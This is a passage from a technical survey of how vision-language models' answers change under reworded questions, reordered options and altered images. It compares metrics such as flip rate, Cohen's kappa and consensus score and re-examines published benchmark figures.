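*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared answers to different wordings of a question with repeated answers to one wording, using text-only models at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, correctness varied more often across wordings than across repeated answers. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the figures were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeated answers. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on a factual test, where it got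 only about 1% of questions right, so correctness could hardly vary.

Average similarity can make the effect of rewording look small. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 42 language models on open-ended prompts, with 20 responses to each prompt. Similarity averaged 0.821 between responses to the same wording and 0.781 between responses to the original and its paraphrases. Texts on the same topic have fairly similar embeddings even if they make different points, so the content may change more than the 0.04 difference suggests.

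Repeating the unchanged question is one possible baseline, but it can show only that the effect of a rewording is larger than chance. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that researchers who study a particular change to a prompt should compare its effect with that of ordinary paraphrases that alter a similar share of the tokens. For instance, someone who suspects that negation is especially disruptive should show that it changes more answers than other, equally extensive rewordings.

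### The MM-R3 results

Chou and colleagues included a repeated-question control in MM-R3. For the rephrasing part of the benchmark, they took questions of more than ten words from two datasets, InfographicsVQA and OK-VQA (about photographs, but requiring outside knowledge). GPT-3.5 reworded each question three ways, giving 3,516 rephrased questions about 760 images. Other parts of the benchmark change the style of the image or mask an object in it.

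Chou and colleagues scored accuracy by string match and agreement as the share of pairs of replies with a similarity above 0.7. If a model answers the three rewordings with "copper", "copper" and "yes", only one of the three pairs matches, so the item scores 33.3%. In another example, the replies "columbia", "north face" and "no" have pairwise similarities of 0.27, 0.14 and 0.24, so the item scores zero. If the reference is "north face", accuracy on this item is 33.3%. (Chou and colleagues also combine correctness and consistency into one overall score.)

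For the control, they put the identical question and image to each model four times.

| Model | Agreement, same question repeated | Agreement, rewordings | Accuracy, same question repeated | Accuracy, rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 100% | 48.15% | 30.29% | 25.13% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 58.58% | 36.71% | 40.10% | 30.44% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 48.47% | 40.02% | 31.01% |
| MoE-LLaVA | 81.83% | 45.32% | 34.47% | 28.85% |
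| Qwen-VL-Chat | 93.25% | 55.34% | 52.05% | 36.31% |
| BLIP-3 | 80.00% | 47.70% | 32.70% | 30.94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.75% | 58.26% | 47.50% | 39.35% |
| GPT-4V | 76.09% | 55.26% | 53.26% | 50.22% |
| GPT-4o | 85.42% | 60.87% | 57.06% | 46.99% |

Agreement was 21 to 52 points lower across rewordings for all nine models. Accuracy was also lower, by 2 to 16 points, so in this test the losses from rewording outweighed the gains.

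Invalid rewordings explain part of the difference. If 93% of rewordings are valid, as the human check found, at most about 14% of pairs contain an invalid one. That leaves at least 10 points of GPT-4o's 25-point drop unexplained. Chou and colleagues also had a VLM, InternVL-26B, check every rewording. It accepted only 88%, which they consider a lower bound on the share that are valid. At that rate, up to 24% of pairs could contain an invalid rewording, enough to explain almost all of GPT-4o's drop but less than half of BLIP-2's.

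A fair comparison of how sensitive BLIP-2 and mPLUG-Owl2 are to wording needs the same temperature for both. BLIP-2 lost 52 points of agreement and mPLUG-Owl2 lost 22, but the models ran at different temperatures, so these losses don't show that BLIP-2 is far more sensitive. BLIP-2 gave the same results at every temperature setting, and its repeated answers never varied. mPLUG-Owl2's repeated answers already disagreed in 41% of pairs, so it had less agreement to lose. When Chou and colleagues lowered mPLUG-Owl2's temperature from 0.7 to 0.2, its agreement across rewordings rose from 36.7% to 48.6%, about the same as BLIP-2's.

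The 80% for BLIP-3 is also puzzling. Its results on the rewordings were identical at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1, which suggests that its decoding wasn't random. If so, its repeated answers should have agreed every time.

### Why temperature zero doesn't make a model consistent

At temperature zero, the same image and question produce the same token probabilities, and the model picks the most likely token at each step, so its answer is the same every time. A reworded question q′ is a different input, so it produces different probabilities, and the decoding rule doesn't require M(I, q′) to equal M(I, q). This is how answers from BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 could agree for 100% of repeated questions but only 48% of pairs of rewordings.

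Scoring the candidates directly gives the same result, even though it involves no random choice. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* compared the top-scoring candidates of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Next and InternVL2 across the eight wordings of the colour test. On average, the top candidate stayed the same in 81.7% of cases and changed at least once in the other 18.3%.

Greedy decoding can exaggerate small effects of wording. If "coat" has a probability of 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under another, with "jersey" taking the rest, the greedy answer changes although the probabilities barely differ. At temperature 1, two answers would agree about 50% of the time whether they came from the same wording or different ones, so the control would correctly show almost no effect. Testing at both settings helps to distinguish near-ties from large shifts in probability.

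Even at temperature zero, answers are not perfectly repeatable. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* found that repeated greedy runs of one wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. The order in which a computer adds numbers can vary between runs, which changes the rounding errors, and a tiny difference is enough to decide a near-tie between possible next tokens. The repeated-question control is therefore worth running at temperature zero as well.

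### Newer measurements

The nine models in the MM-R3 table date from 2024 or earlier. *Test-Time Consistency* later ran the same reworded questions on other open models and reported agreement of 65.8% for Qwen2-VL, 64.5% for Idefics2, 49.2% for LLaVA-Next and 46.9% for InternVL3. InternVL3, the newest of the four, had the lowest agreement. The paper has no control in which a question is repeated with identical wording, but LLaVA-Next was run at temperature zero, so chance can explain little of its disagreement.

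Agreement also depends heavily on the questions, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which question set was used. In a separate test on OK-VQA with the same similarity threshold, *Test-Time Consistency* reports agreement of 94.8% for Qwen2-VL, 85.8% for LLaVA-Next and 81.0% for InternVL3.

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested two somewhat more recent closed models, using settings meant to remove randomness. They report that rewording changed 19.3% of GPT-5-mini's answers and 22.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. They tested these two only on the 500 chest X-ray questions that had caused the most changes in other models, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

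## Measuring whether the answer stays the same

Once a tester has comparable answers to every wording, there are several ways to turn them into a consistency score. Four common ones are average change rate, flip rate, pairwise agreement and answer entropy. All four compare the model's answers only with each other, so a tester can compute them without reference answers. (If decoding is random, part of each score reflects chance and not wording.)

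### Four scores for the same answers

- Average change rate is the share of variant answers that differ from the answer to the original question.
- Flip rate is the share of items on which at least one variant changes the answer to the original question.
- Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of answers to the same item that match, averaged over items. Four wordings make six pairs.
- Answer entropy measures how widely the answers to an item scatter. If pₐ is the share of wordings that received answer a, the entropy is H = −Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ. It is 0 if all the answers are the same, 1 bit if they split evenly between two, and 2 bits if four wordings receive four different answers.

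Model A from the earlier example scores perfectly on all four measures, with no changes, no flips, 100% agreement and zero entropy. The table shows the calculations for model B.

| Item | B is right on | Changed variants | Flip | Matching pairs | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W1, W2, W3 | 1 of 3 | yes | 3 of 6 | 0.81 |
| 2 | W1, W2, W4 | 1 of 3 | yes | 3 of 6 | 0.81 |
| 3 | W1, W3 | 2 of 3 | yes | 2 of 6 | 1.00 |
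| 4 | W2, W4 | 2 of 3 | yes | 2 of 6 | 1.00 |
| 5 | W3, W4 | 2 of 3 | yes | 2 of 6 | 1.00 |
| All | | 8/15 = 53% | 100% | 40% | 0.92 |

The average change rate depends on which wording counts as the original. If W3 were the original, B's rate would be 10/15, or 67%. Averaged over all four possible originals, the rate is 60%, which is 100% minus the pairwise agreement. Pairwise agreement is therefore better if no wording has special status. If a hospital always asks a question in one standard form, the change rate from that form is more useful.

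The flip rate doesn't have this problem. If any two answers to an item differ, at least one of them differs from the original's answer, whichever wording is treated as the original. Only a rate computed per rewording is asymmetric, though Sadanandan and Behzadan describe their flip rate that way because it compares rewordings with an original. They also computed a pairwise disagreement rate on 500 questions, which correlated with their flip rate at 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order.

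Entropy usually rises as pairwise agreement falls. Both measures distinguish a model that switches between two answers from one that gives a new answer each time, but the flip rate does not. Some researchers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats).

None of the four scores detects a change in the model's confidence that leaves its answer the same. For yes/no questions, a tester with access to the model's probabilities can also compare the margin, log P(yes) − log P(no), across rewordings. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives an example from MedGemma-4B. The margin was 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and −0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?", so the model went from a near-certain "yes" to a slight "no". A drop from 8.75 to 0.5 would have been almost as large,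 but the answer would have stayed "yes", so no score based on answers would have registered it.

### Why flip rates from different tests are hard to compare

Sadanandan and Behzadan use an example to define a pair-level and a question-level flip rate. If one of four rewordings changes the answer to a question, that question enters the average as 25% for the pair-level rate and 100% for the question-level rate. Both are called "flip rate", so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

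Sadanandan and Behzadan's own benchmark, PSF-Med, shows how easily the flip rate and the average change rate get confused. The PSF-Med paper defines a flip per question, but the caption of its main results table labels the rates "per-paraphrase". For MedGemma-4B on PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, this table gives 13.1%, while a later experiment on a subset of PadChest questions starts from a flip rate of 42.4%. Both figures could describe the same behaviour, because with m variants per item, the flip rate is at least the average change rate and at most m times as high. PadChest questions have four rewordings on average, so if the average change rate is 13.1%, the flip rate could be anywhere from 13% to 52%.

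Where the flip rate falls in this range depends on how the changes cluster. Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered versions of each NaturalBench image, for example by shifting it a few pixels, cropping it or rotating it. On average, 7% of these alterations changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer. If every alteration had an independent 7% chance of doing so, the flip rate would be

1 − 0.93²⁷ ≈ 86%.

The observed flip rate was 36%. The changes were concentrated in a minority of items, whose answers changed under an average of about five of the 27 alterations. Answer changes caused by rewording can also be concentrated in a minority of items. In the colour test in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, answers to the seven rewordings agreed with the answer to the original 93.9% of the time. With that level of agreement, independent changes would produce a flip rate of 36%, twice the 18.3%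 that the study found.

Adding variants can raise a flip rate but never lower it. A tester can't convert a three-variant rate into a ten-variant rate without knowing how the changes cluster. However, a tester who has ten variants per item can draw three at random many times and average the resulting flip rates, which gives a figure comparable with a three-variant test. Entropy also tends to rise with the number of wordings. Average change rate and pairwise agreement have no such tendency, provided that the extra variants are of the same kind.

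### How accuracy limits the change rate

When each question has exactly one right answer, a model that answers two wordings differently must be wrong on at least one of them. The share of answers that change therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. For example, a model that is 95% accurate on both wordings can change at most 10% of its answers.

The counts from the first section show when the change rate reaches this limit. Of N items, the model loses L and gains G when the question is reworded. Let D be the number on which it gives two different wrong answers, and S the number on which it gives the same wrong answer twice. Then

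change rate = (L + G + D) / N,

sum of error rates = (L + G + 2D + 2S) / N.

The change rate equals the sum of the two error rates only if the model is never wrong on both wordings of an item. Model B is wrong on items 4 and 5 under W1 and on items 1 and 3 under W4, so its two error rates of 40% add up to a change rate of 80%. The change rate must also be at least the difference between the two accuracies. With accuracies of 95% and 88%, between 7% and 17% of the answers change.

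Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, proved the upper limit for two separately trained models that answer the same questions, and credited a similar result to a 2004 paper by Madani and others. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) derives it from the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two sets of answers is at most the sum of their distances from the right answers. Both arguments hold wherever the two sets of answers come from, so they also apply to one model answering two wordings of the same questions.

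Real change rates can be well below the limit. Bhojanapalli and colleagues repeatedly trained the same image classifier from different random starting points. Its accuracy was about 91.7% each time, so two runs could have disagreed on up to 16.7% of images, but they disagreed on 8.0%. The researchers conclude that disagreement has to be measured because it can't be inferred from accuracy.

The limit can be used to check published figures. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that a medical VLM with 78.7% accuracy "flips on 74% of predictions". If each question had one rewording, the model would have to be wrong on at least 74 − 21.3 = 52.7% of the rewordings. Either accuracy was much lower on the rewordings, or the 74% counts questions on which any of several rewordings changed the answer. The second reading allows much higher flip rates,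 because the limit is then the sum of the error rates on all the wordings, including the original. With 95% accuracy on each wording, the limit is 20% for three rewordings and 55% for ten.

High accuracy mathematically limits how often a model can change its answers, which accounts for part of the −0.95 correlation between accuracy and flip rate in the first section. This limit does not hold if a rewording changes the right answer or if a question has several acceptable answers. For example, a model that switches from "diced" to "cubed" may be right both times.

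### Agreement by chance on yes/no questions

A model that answers yes/no questions by tossing a coin gives matching answers to two wordings half the time. If it prefers one of the answers, they match more often. Let y₁ and y₂ be the shares of "yes" answers under the two wordings. If the answer to one wording were unrelated to the answer to the other, the expected agreement would be

pₑ = y₁y₂ + (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂).

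Researchers who study agreement between human raters face the same problem, and many of them use a correction called Cohen's kappa. It belongs to a family of scores that, as *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) explains, share one formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for less than that. Suppose that two models each agree with themselves on 80% of questions. One says "yes" half the time, so its pₑ is 0.50 and its kappa is 0.60. The other says "yes" 80% of the time under both wordings, so its pₑ is 0.68 and its kappa is only 0.38.

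For more than two wordings, a tester can average kappa over all pairs or use Fleiss' kappa, which handles several raters. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) extends Fleiss' kappa further. Multiple-choice questions need a different estimate of chance agreement if every item has its own options, since there are no shares of "yes" to compute. With k options, a simple estimate is 1/k, the agreement of a model that picks at random. Model B's pairwise agreement of 40% on four-option questions, corrected for chance, is then (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20.

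Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose a model says "yes" to both wordings of 90 questions out of 100. For the other ten, it says "yes" to only the first wording in five cases and only the second in five. Its agreement is 90%, but pₑ is 0.905, so kappa is −0.05. If the model says "yes" every time, the formula gives 0/0. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) criticises kappa for these failures and discusses alternatives, including Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2y(1 − y), where y is the overall share of "yes". For the same 100 questions, AC1 is 0.89.

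AC1 may be too lenient for testing a VLM, because a model that says "yes" to everything scores a perfect 1. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B only to give the same answer to reworded questions, it learned to say "yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. Kappa is undefined for such a model, which at least lets the tester see that something is wrong. Balancing the questions is safer still. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's main test, the right answer was "yes" for 79 questions and "no" for the other 79, so a model could not be accurate while saying "yes" nearly all the time.

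With reference answers, a tester can instead calculate how much agreement accuracy alone would produce. Two yes/no answers to the same question match if and only if both are right or both are wrong. If errors under the two wordings were independent, the expected agreement would be a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies under each wording. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, gives an expected agreement of 90.5% for two observers who are each 95% accurate. A model with 95% accuracy under both wordings and 91% agreement has therefore shown almost no tendency to repeat its errors on the same items. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses the expected agreement as pₑ in the kappa formula to separate consistency from accuracy.

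The same calculation works for A and B, because each gives only one wrong answer per item. If errors fell at random, 60% accuracy on both wordings would give 52% agreement. Model A's kappa is 1, and model B's is (0.40 − 0.52)/0.48 = −0.25. B is an extreme example, because its errors move between items more than random errors would.

### Stable answers are more often right

Rosenfeld and colleagues reworded questions and altered images. They also had a language model translate each question into 11 languages and add a request to answer in English. The table compares the rewording results from the first section with those for the other changes, all for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench. The last column is calculated from the other figures and the model's overall accuracy of 78.7%, and could be off by a few points because of rounding.

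| Same answer under all | Share of items | Accuracy on these items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewordings | 67% | 85% | 66% |
| translations | 61% | 87% | 66% |
| image changes | 71% | 88% | 56% |
| image changes and rewordings | 55% | 89% | 66% |
| image changes, rewordings and translations | 43% | 91% | 69% |

The flip rate was thus 33% for rewordings and 39% for translations. These are roughly comparable, with ten rewordings against 11 translations, though the translations also add an instruction. (The 71% for image changes doesn't match the flip rate of 36% reported elsewhere in the paper, which would leave 64% of items stable.)

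Each added test selects a smaller and more accurate group of answers, but the gain is modest. A user who accepted only the answers that passed all three tests would discard 57% of them to raise accuracy from 79% to 91%, and most of the discarded answers would be right.

In Rosenfeld and colleagues' data, the model's confidence correlated strongly with stability under image changes (0.76) but weakly with stability under rewording (0.28), so checking confidence could not have replaced testing with reworded questions. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* reports a more promising result for chest X-ray questions. It uses the entropy of the probabilities behind a single answer, which measures uncertainty and differs from the answer entropy defined above. When a question whose answer flipped was compared with one whose answer didn't, the first had higher entropy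 about 82% of the time.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried to use the stability of smaller open models to predict whether a large closed model would be right. They recorded whether the small models' answers to each item stayed stable under each type of change. They then trained a linear classifier on three quarters of the data to predict from these records whether Gemini 2.0 Flash had answered correctly, and tested it on the remaining quarter. Gemini was right on 82% of NaturalBench questions overall. The classifier could pick out a group of answers that was 92% correct and contained 40% of all Gemini's correct answers. Selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence captured only 21% of them at the same precision.

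This method still needs reference answers, because the classifier has to be trained on cases where it is known whether Gemini was right. The small models' stability may just reflect which questions are hard for any model, but stability under image changes was only weakly correlated between models. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, with the highest between two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The prediction result also comes from one benchmark and one closed model, so it is unclear how well it would apply to newer systems.

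### Rewordings and option order on ScienceQA

Quan, Guinaudeau and Satoh compared the effects of rewording questions and reordering their answer options in *Évaluation de la cohérence des modèles vision-langage*, a French version of a paper first published in 2025. They used 4,203 multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA, a science dataset in which only some questions have images. They tested a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and MM-CoT, a much smaller model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Both had been trained on ScienceQA. GPT-3.5 wrote five rewordings of each question, which people checked. For the reordering test, each model received the options in every possible order.

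Under rewording, MM-CoT was about one percentage point more accurate than LLaVA (91.39% against 90.28%) and about four points more consistent (91.77% against 87.48%). Under reordering, LLaVA was slightly more accurate (91.53% against 90.96%) but less consistent (89.07% against 94.12%).

It isn't obvious what these consistency scores mean. The paper's text describes an average over variants, which would make them 100% minus the average change rate. Its illustration, however, gives an item zero if any answer changes, which would make them 100% minus the flip rate. The accuracy figures settle the matter. On items that Quan and colleagues class as consistent, LLaVA was right 95.10% of the time under rewording, and on inconsistent ones 56.56%. If s is the share of consistent items, then

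95.10s + 56.56(1 − s) = 90.28,

so s is 87.5%, the same as the published score. The calculation also works for MM-CoT, which was right on 94.19% of consistent items and 60.16% of inconsistent ones, and for both models under reordering. The scores are therefore all-or-nothing, and the flip rates under rewording are 12.5% for LLaVA and 8.2% for MM-CoT.

Quan and colleagues suggest that models sometimes get inconsistent items right by luck. These items contribute about 7 points of LLaVA's 90% accuracy. But some of the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent items follows from how inconsistency is defined. If a model changes its answer to a two-option question at least once over six wordings, it must be right on at least one wording and wrong on at least one, so its accuracy on that item is between 17% and 83%. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing accuracy on the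 original question only.

Because the scores are all-or-nothing, they depend on the number of variants. The table shows the share of questions for which each model gave every variant the same answer.

| Options | Alternative orders | LLaVA, reordered | LLaVA, reworded | MM-CoT, reordered | MM-CoT, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 95.4% | 85.2% | 99.6% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 74.2% | 87.1% | 88.4% | 92.8% |
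| 4 | 23 | 89.5% | 92.9% | 91.5% | 94.7% |
| All | | 89.1% | 87.5% | 94.1% | 91.8% |

(The three reordering figures for MM-CoT average to 95.1% when weighted by the number of questions, so one of the published numbers must be wrong.)

The fairest comparison of rewording and reordering is on three-option questions, which had five rewordings and five alternative orders each. Reordering changed LLaVA's answer on 26% of these questions and rewording on 13%. For MM-CoT, the figures were 12% and 7%. On this evidence, reordering disrupts both models more than rewording does. Quan and colleagues conclude the opposite from the bottom row, but more than half of the questions have two options, and these had five rewordings and only one alternative order.

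Some of the sensitivity to order comes from the option letters. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions*, gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 191 questions with two or four options, in every possible order. When the model chose a letter, it picked the same option in every order on only 17% of questions. When they scored the text of the options instead, this rose to 46%, and when they also removed the letters from the question, to 61%. Average accuracy rose much less, from 40% to 47%. (Random guessing would score 36% on this mixture of questions, so the model had little knowledge to be consistent about.)

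The option letters can't explain all the changes, since the answers to 39% of the questions still changed without them. In one example, Cheng and colleagues reordered only the three wrong options and left the right answer, "Mickey Mouse", in second place. The model switched from "Mickey Mouse" to "Bugs Bunny", whether or not the options had letters.

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports larger effects. Shuffling the options changed between 40% and 99% of answers about breast X-rays, while rewording the question left most answers unchanged. The 99% came from a Qwen model and partly reflects a newly added filler option, such as "none of the above", which the model switched to on more than half of the items. Most of the changes in the study were from one wrong answer to another.

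Attempts to reduce inconsistency can make a model's answers more stable without making them more accurate. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of text-only models, compared several ways of asking multiple-choice questions and found that some lowered the flip rate under rotated options without raising accuracy.

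## Measuring whether the answer stays right

Making a model's answers more stable is of little use if they are wrong. Model A scores perfectly on all four measures of agreement, yet it gives the same wrong answer to every wording of items 4 and 5. To check whether a model stays right, a tester has to compare each answer with the reference answer and then look at several wordings of the item together.

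### The consensus score

Shah and colleagues proposed the consensus score CS(k) for this purpose. The tester forms every possible group of k wordings of an item and counts the groups in which the model answers all k correctly. Suppose that an item has n wordings and the model is right on c of them. There are C(n, k) groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A group passes only if all its members are among the c wordings that the model got right, and there are C(c, k) such groups. The item's score is therefore

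C(c, k) / C(n, k),

and CS(k) is the average over all items. If c is smaller than k, no group passes and the item scores zero.

| Items | Right wordings | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, items 1 to 3 | 4 of 4 | 4/4 | 6/6 | 4/4 | 1/1 |
| A, items 4 and 5 | 0 of 4 | 0/4 | 0/6 | 0/4 | 0/1 |
| **CS(k) for A** | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, items 1 and 2 | 3 of 4 | 3/4 | 3/6 | 1/4 | 0/1 |
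| B, items 3 to 5 | 2 of 4 | 2/4 | 1/6 | 0/4 | 0/1 |
| **CS(k) for B** | | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |

CS(1) is accuracy averaged over all the wordings, so it can't distinguish the two models. CS(4) is the share of items that a model gets right every time, which is three out of five for A and none for B.

A model with 60% accuracy over these 20 questions can't score higher than A or lower than B at any k, because A's right answers are concentrated on as few items as possible and B's are spread as evenly as possible. If every answer had an independent 60% chance of being right, the expected scores for k = 1 to 4 would be 60%, 36%, 22% and 13%.

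CS(k) is also the probability that the model is right on all k wordings when an item is picked at random and then k of its wordings are picked at random. CS(2)/CS(1) is therefore the chance that a model is right on a second wording, given that it was right on the first. This ratio is 100% for A and 50% for B. If the hospital has checked that a model answers one wording of a question correctly, the ratio estimates how likely the model is to answer another wording correctly.

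Because k is fixed, CS(k) doesn't tend to fall as the tester adds variants of the same kind. This makes a CS(3) from ten wordings per item comparable with a CS(3) from four, whereas flip rates from the two tests would not be comparable.

CS(k) differs from the share of items on which a model is right at least k times, though the two are easy to confuse. B would get 100%, 100%, 40% and 0% on the latter.

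CS(k) also doesn't distinguish repeated errors from scattered ones. Suppose that A's four answers to each of items 4 and 5 were still wrong, but only two of the four matched. Its CS(k) would still be 60% at every k, but its pairwise agreement would fall from 100% to 67%. A tester who wants to tell the two kinds of error apart therefore needs an agreement score as well.

### Partial credit counts as correct

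Shah and colleagues count an answer as correct if it earns any VQA credit. Matching one of the ten human answers is enough, although that earns a credit of only 0.3. For the question about how the vegetables are being cut, "diced", "cubed" and "with knife" would all count as correct.

This rule raises the score. MUTAN's accuracy, averaged over the original questions and their rewordings, is 49.9%, but its CS(1) is 56.7%. For all seven models in Shah and colleagues' results, CS(1) is between 6.5 and 6.9 points higher than this average accuracy.

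The rule also means that a model can change its answer with every rewording and still get full marks. This is reasonable when the answers are "diced" and "cubed", but less so for a yes/no question on which the ten people disagreed. A tester can require a higher score for each answer, such as full credit, but should say so, because results from the two versions aren't comparable. The problem doesn't arise for multiple-choice questions with one right option.

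### VQA-Rephrasings and cycle-consistent training

Shah and colleagues computed these scores on VQA-Rephrasings, their dataset of 162,016 questions, made up of original questions and human rewordings of them. The originals come from the validation set of the VQA v2 benchmark, and each is about a different image. Questions in VQA-Rephrasings average 7.15 words, compared with 6.32 in VQA v2.

Some rewordings don't keep the exact meaning of the question. One item contains both "Does this harbor cater to luxury yachts or fishing boats?" and "Are there more yachts or fishing boats?", which would have different right answers in a fishing harbour full of visiting yachts.

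They also proposed cycle-consistency, a training method to make models more robust to rewording. The VQA model answers a question. A second model then writes a new question from the image and that answer, and the VQA model answers the new question. Training penalises the VQA model if this second answer differs from the reference answer to the original question.

The method fails if the generated questions are bad. When Shah and colleagues used every generated question, the accuracy of the VQA model Pythia on the VQA v2 validation set fell from 65.8% to 62.1%. They therefore kept only questions that the VQA model answered correctly or whose encoding was close to that of the original question, and accuracy rose to 66.0%.

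In the table, "CC" marks models with this training. BUTD, Pythia and BAN all weight the regions of an image by their relevance to the question. None of the models was trained on VQA-Rephrasings.

| Model | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 56.7% | 43.6% | 38.9% | 32.8% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| BUTD | 60.6% | 47.0% | 40.5% | 34.5% | 61.5% | 51.2% |
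| BUTD + CC | 61.7% | 50.8% | 44.7% | 42.6% | 62.4% | 52.6% |
| Pythia | 63.4% | 52.0% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 64.1% | 54.2% |
| Pythia + CC | 64.4% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 44.3% | 64.5% | 55.7% |
| BAN | 64.9% | 53.1% | 47.5% | 39.9% | 65.0% | 55.9% |
| BAN + CC | 65.8% | 56.9% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 65.9% | 56.6% |

Cycle-consistent training raised BAN's accuracy by less than one point on both original and reworded questions, but it raised CS(4) by more than eight points. The model gave only slightly more right answers, and more of them fell on the same items. BAN became less like B in the running example and more like A.

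However, the exact values need some caution. With four wordings per item, the drop in CS(k) at each step cannot grow as k increases. An item with three right answers loses 25 points at each step, and items with one or two right answers lose most of their score early. But BAN loses 5.6 points from k = 2 to k = 3 and 7.6 from k = 3 to k = 4. MUTAN and both versions of Pythia show the same impossible pattern, so at least some of their scores must come from a different calculation or contain errors.

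#### Recovering the number of right answers per item

A later set of results passes this test. Kant, Moudgil and colleagues (2020), in *Contrast and Classify*, trained a transformer-based VQA model with a contrastive loss. This pulls together the model's internal representations of a question and its rewordings, and pushes apart those of questions with different answers. The baseline was the same model trained on the same machine-made rewordings without that loss. On VQA-Rephrasings, the contrastive loss changed the scores as follows:

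| Training | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without contrastive loss | 67.58 | 60.04 | 55.53 | 52.36 |
| With contrastive loss | 68.62 | 61.42 | 57.08 | 53.99 |

With four wordings per item, the scores CS(1) to CS(4) determine the share of items on which the model was right zero, one, two, three or four times. Let p₄ be the share with four right answers, p₃ the share with three, and so on. Only items with four right answers count towards CS(4), so p₄ = CS(4). An item with three right answers counts a quarter as much towards CS(3) as an item with four, so p₃ = 4 × (CS(3) − CS(4)). The tester then finds p₂ from CS(2) and p₁ from CS(1) in the same way.

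| Right wordings | Without contrastive loss | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.4% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 0 | 20.2% | 19.7% |

The model was thus sometimes right and sometimes wrong on about 27% of items before the change and 26% after it. The improvement is real but small. CS(2)/CS(1) rose only from 88.8% to 89.5%. (For BAN, the same calculation gives −12% as the share of items with two right answers, which confirms that something is wrong with those figures.)

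Kant and colleagues also compare models of similar accuracy. Without added rewordings, their transformer scored 66.5% on the VQA v2 validation set, slightly below the 66.8% of BAN with cycle-consistent training. But its CS(4) was 51.8%, almost four points higher than BAN's.

### Q3R and pairs of questions

Whitehead and colleagues used the consensus score on VQA P2, their set of synonym, paraphrase and antonym variants. Each pair consists of an original question and one variant, and it counts only if the model answers both correctly. This is CS(2) with two wordings in the notation above. Antonyms need no special treatment, because a model that answers "yes" to both the original question and its antonym variant fails the pair.

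Whitehead and colleagues designed their training method, Q3R, for neural module networks. These are VQA models made of small sub-networks, called modules, that each handle a task such as finding an object or describing it. A controller reads the question and sets how much weight each module gets at each step. Q3R penalises the controller for using different weights on a question and its variant, since the two should need the same steps. They tried it on three such networks.

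| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, variants | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackNMN | 66.9 | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| StackNMN + Q3R | 67.4 | 66.9 | 72.2 |
| HybridNet | 67.0 | 63.3 | 66.6 |
| HybridNet + Q3R | 67.4 | 67.0 | 72.5 |
| XNM | 68.3 | 64.7 | 68.8 |
| XNM + Q3R | 68.9 | 68.1 | 74.4 |

XNM's consensus score rose by 5.6 points, but its accuracy on the original questions rose by only 0.6, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown almost none of the effect. Measuring accuracy separately on the variants would have shown part of it, since that accuracy rose by 3.4 points.

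XNM's consensus score is higher than either of its accuracies, which must be because of partial credit. Whitehead and colleagues take the score from Shah and colleagues, so an answer with a credit of 0.3 adds 0.3 to accuracy but counts as fully correct in the consensus score. Without partial credit, the consensus score couldn't be higher than either accuracy, because a model can't be right on both questions of a pair more often than it is right on the harder one.

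The gains also varied by type of variant. XNM's consensus score rose from 76.0 to 84.7 on antonyms and from 67.6 to 72.9 on synonyms, but only from 60.7 to 61.8 on paraphrases, where its average accuracy fell slightly.

Much of the improvement may be specific to these substitutions, because Q3R trained on variants made with the same rules as the test questions. On the human rewordings in VQA-Rephrasings, Q3R raised XNM's consensus score by only 0.4 points and its accuracy by 0.7.

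### Worst-case accuracy and other ways to combine wordings

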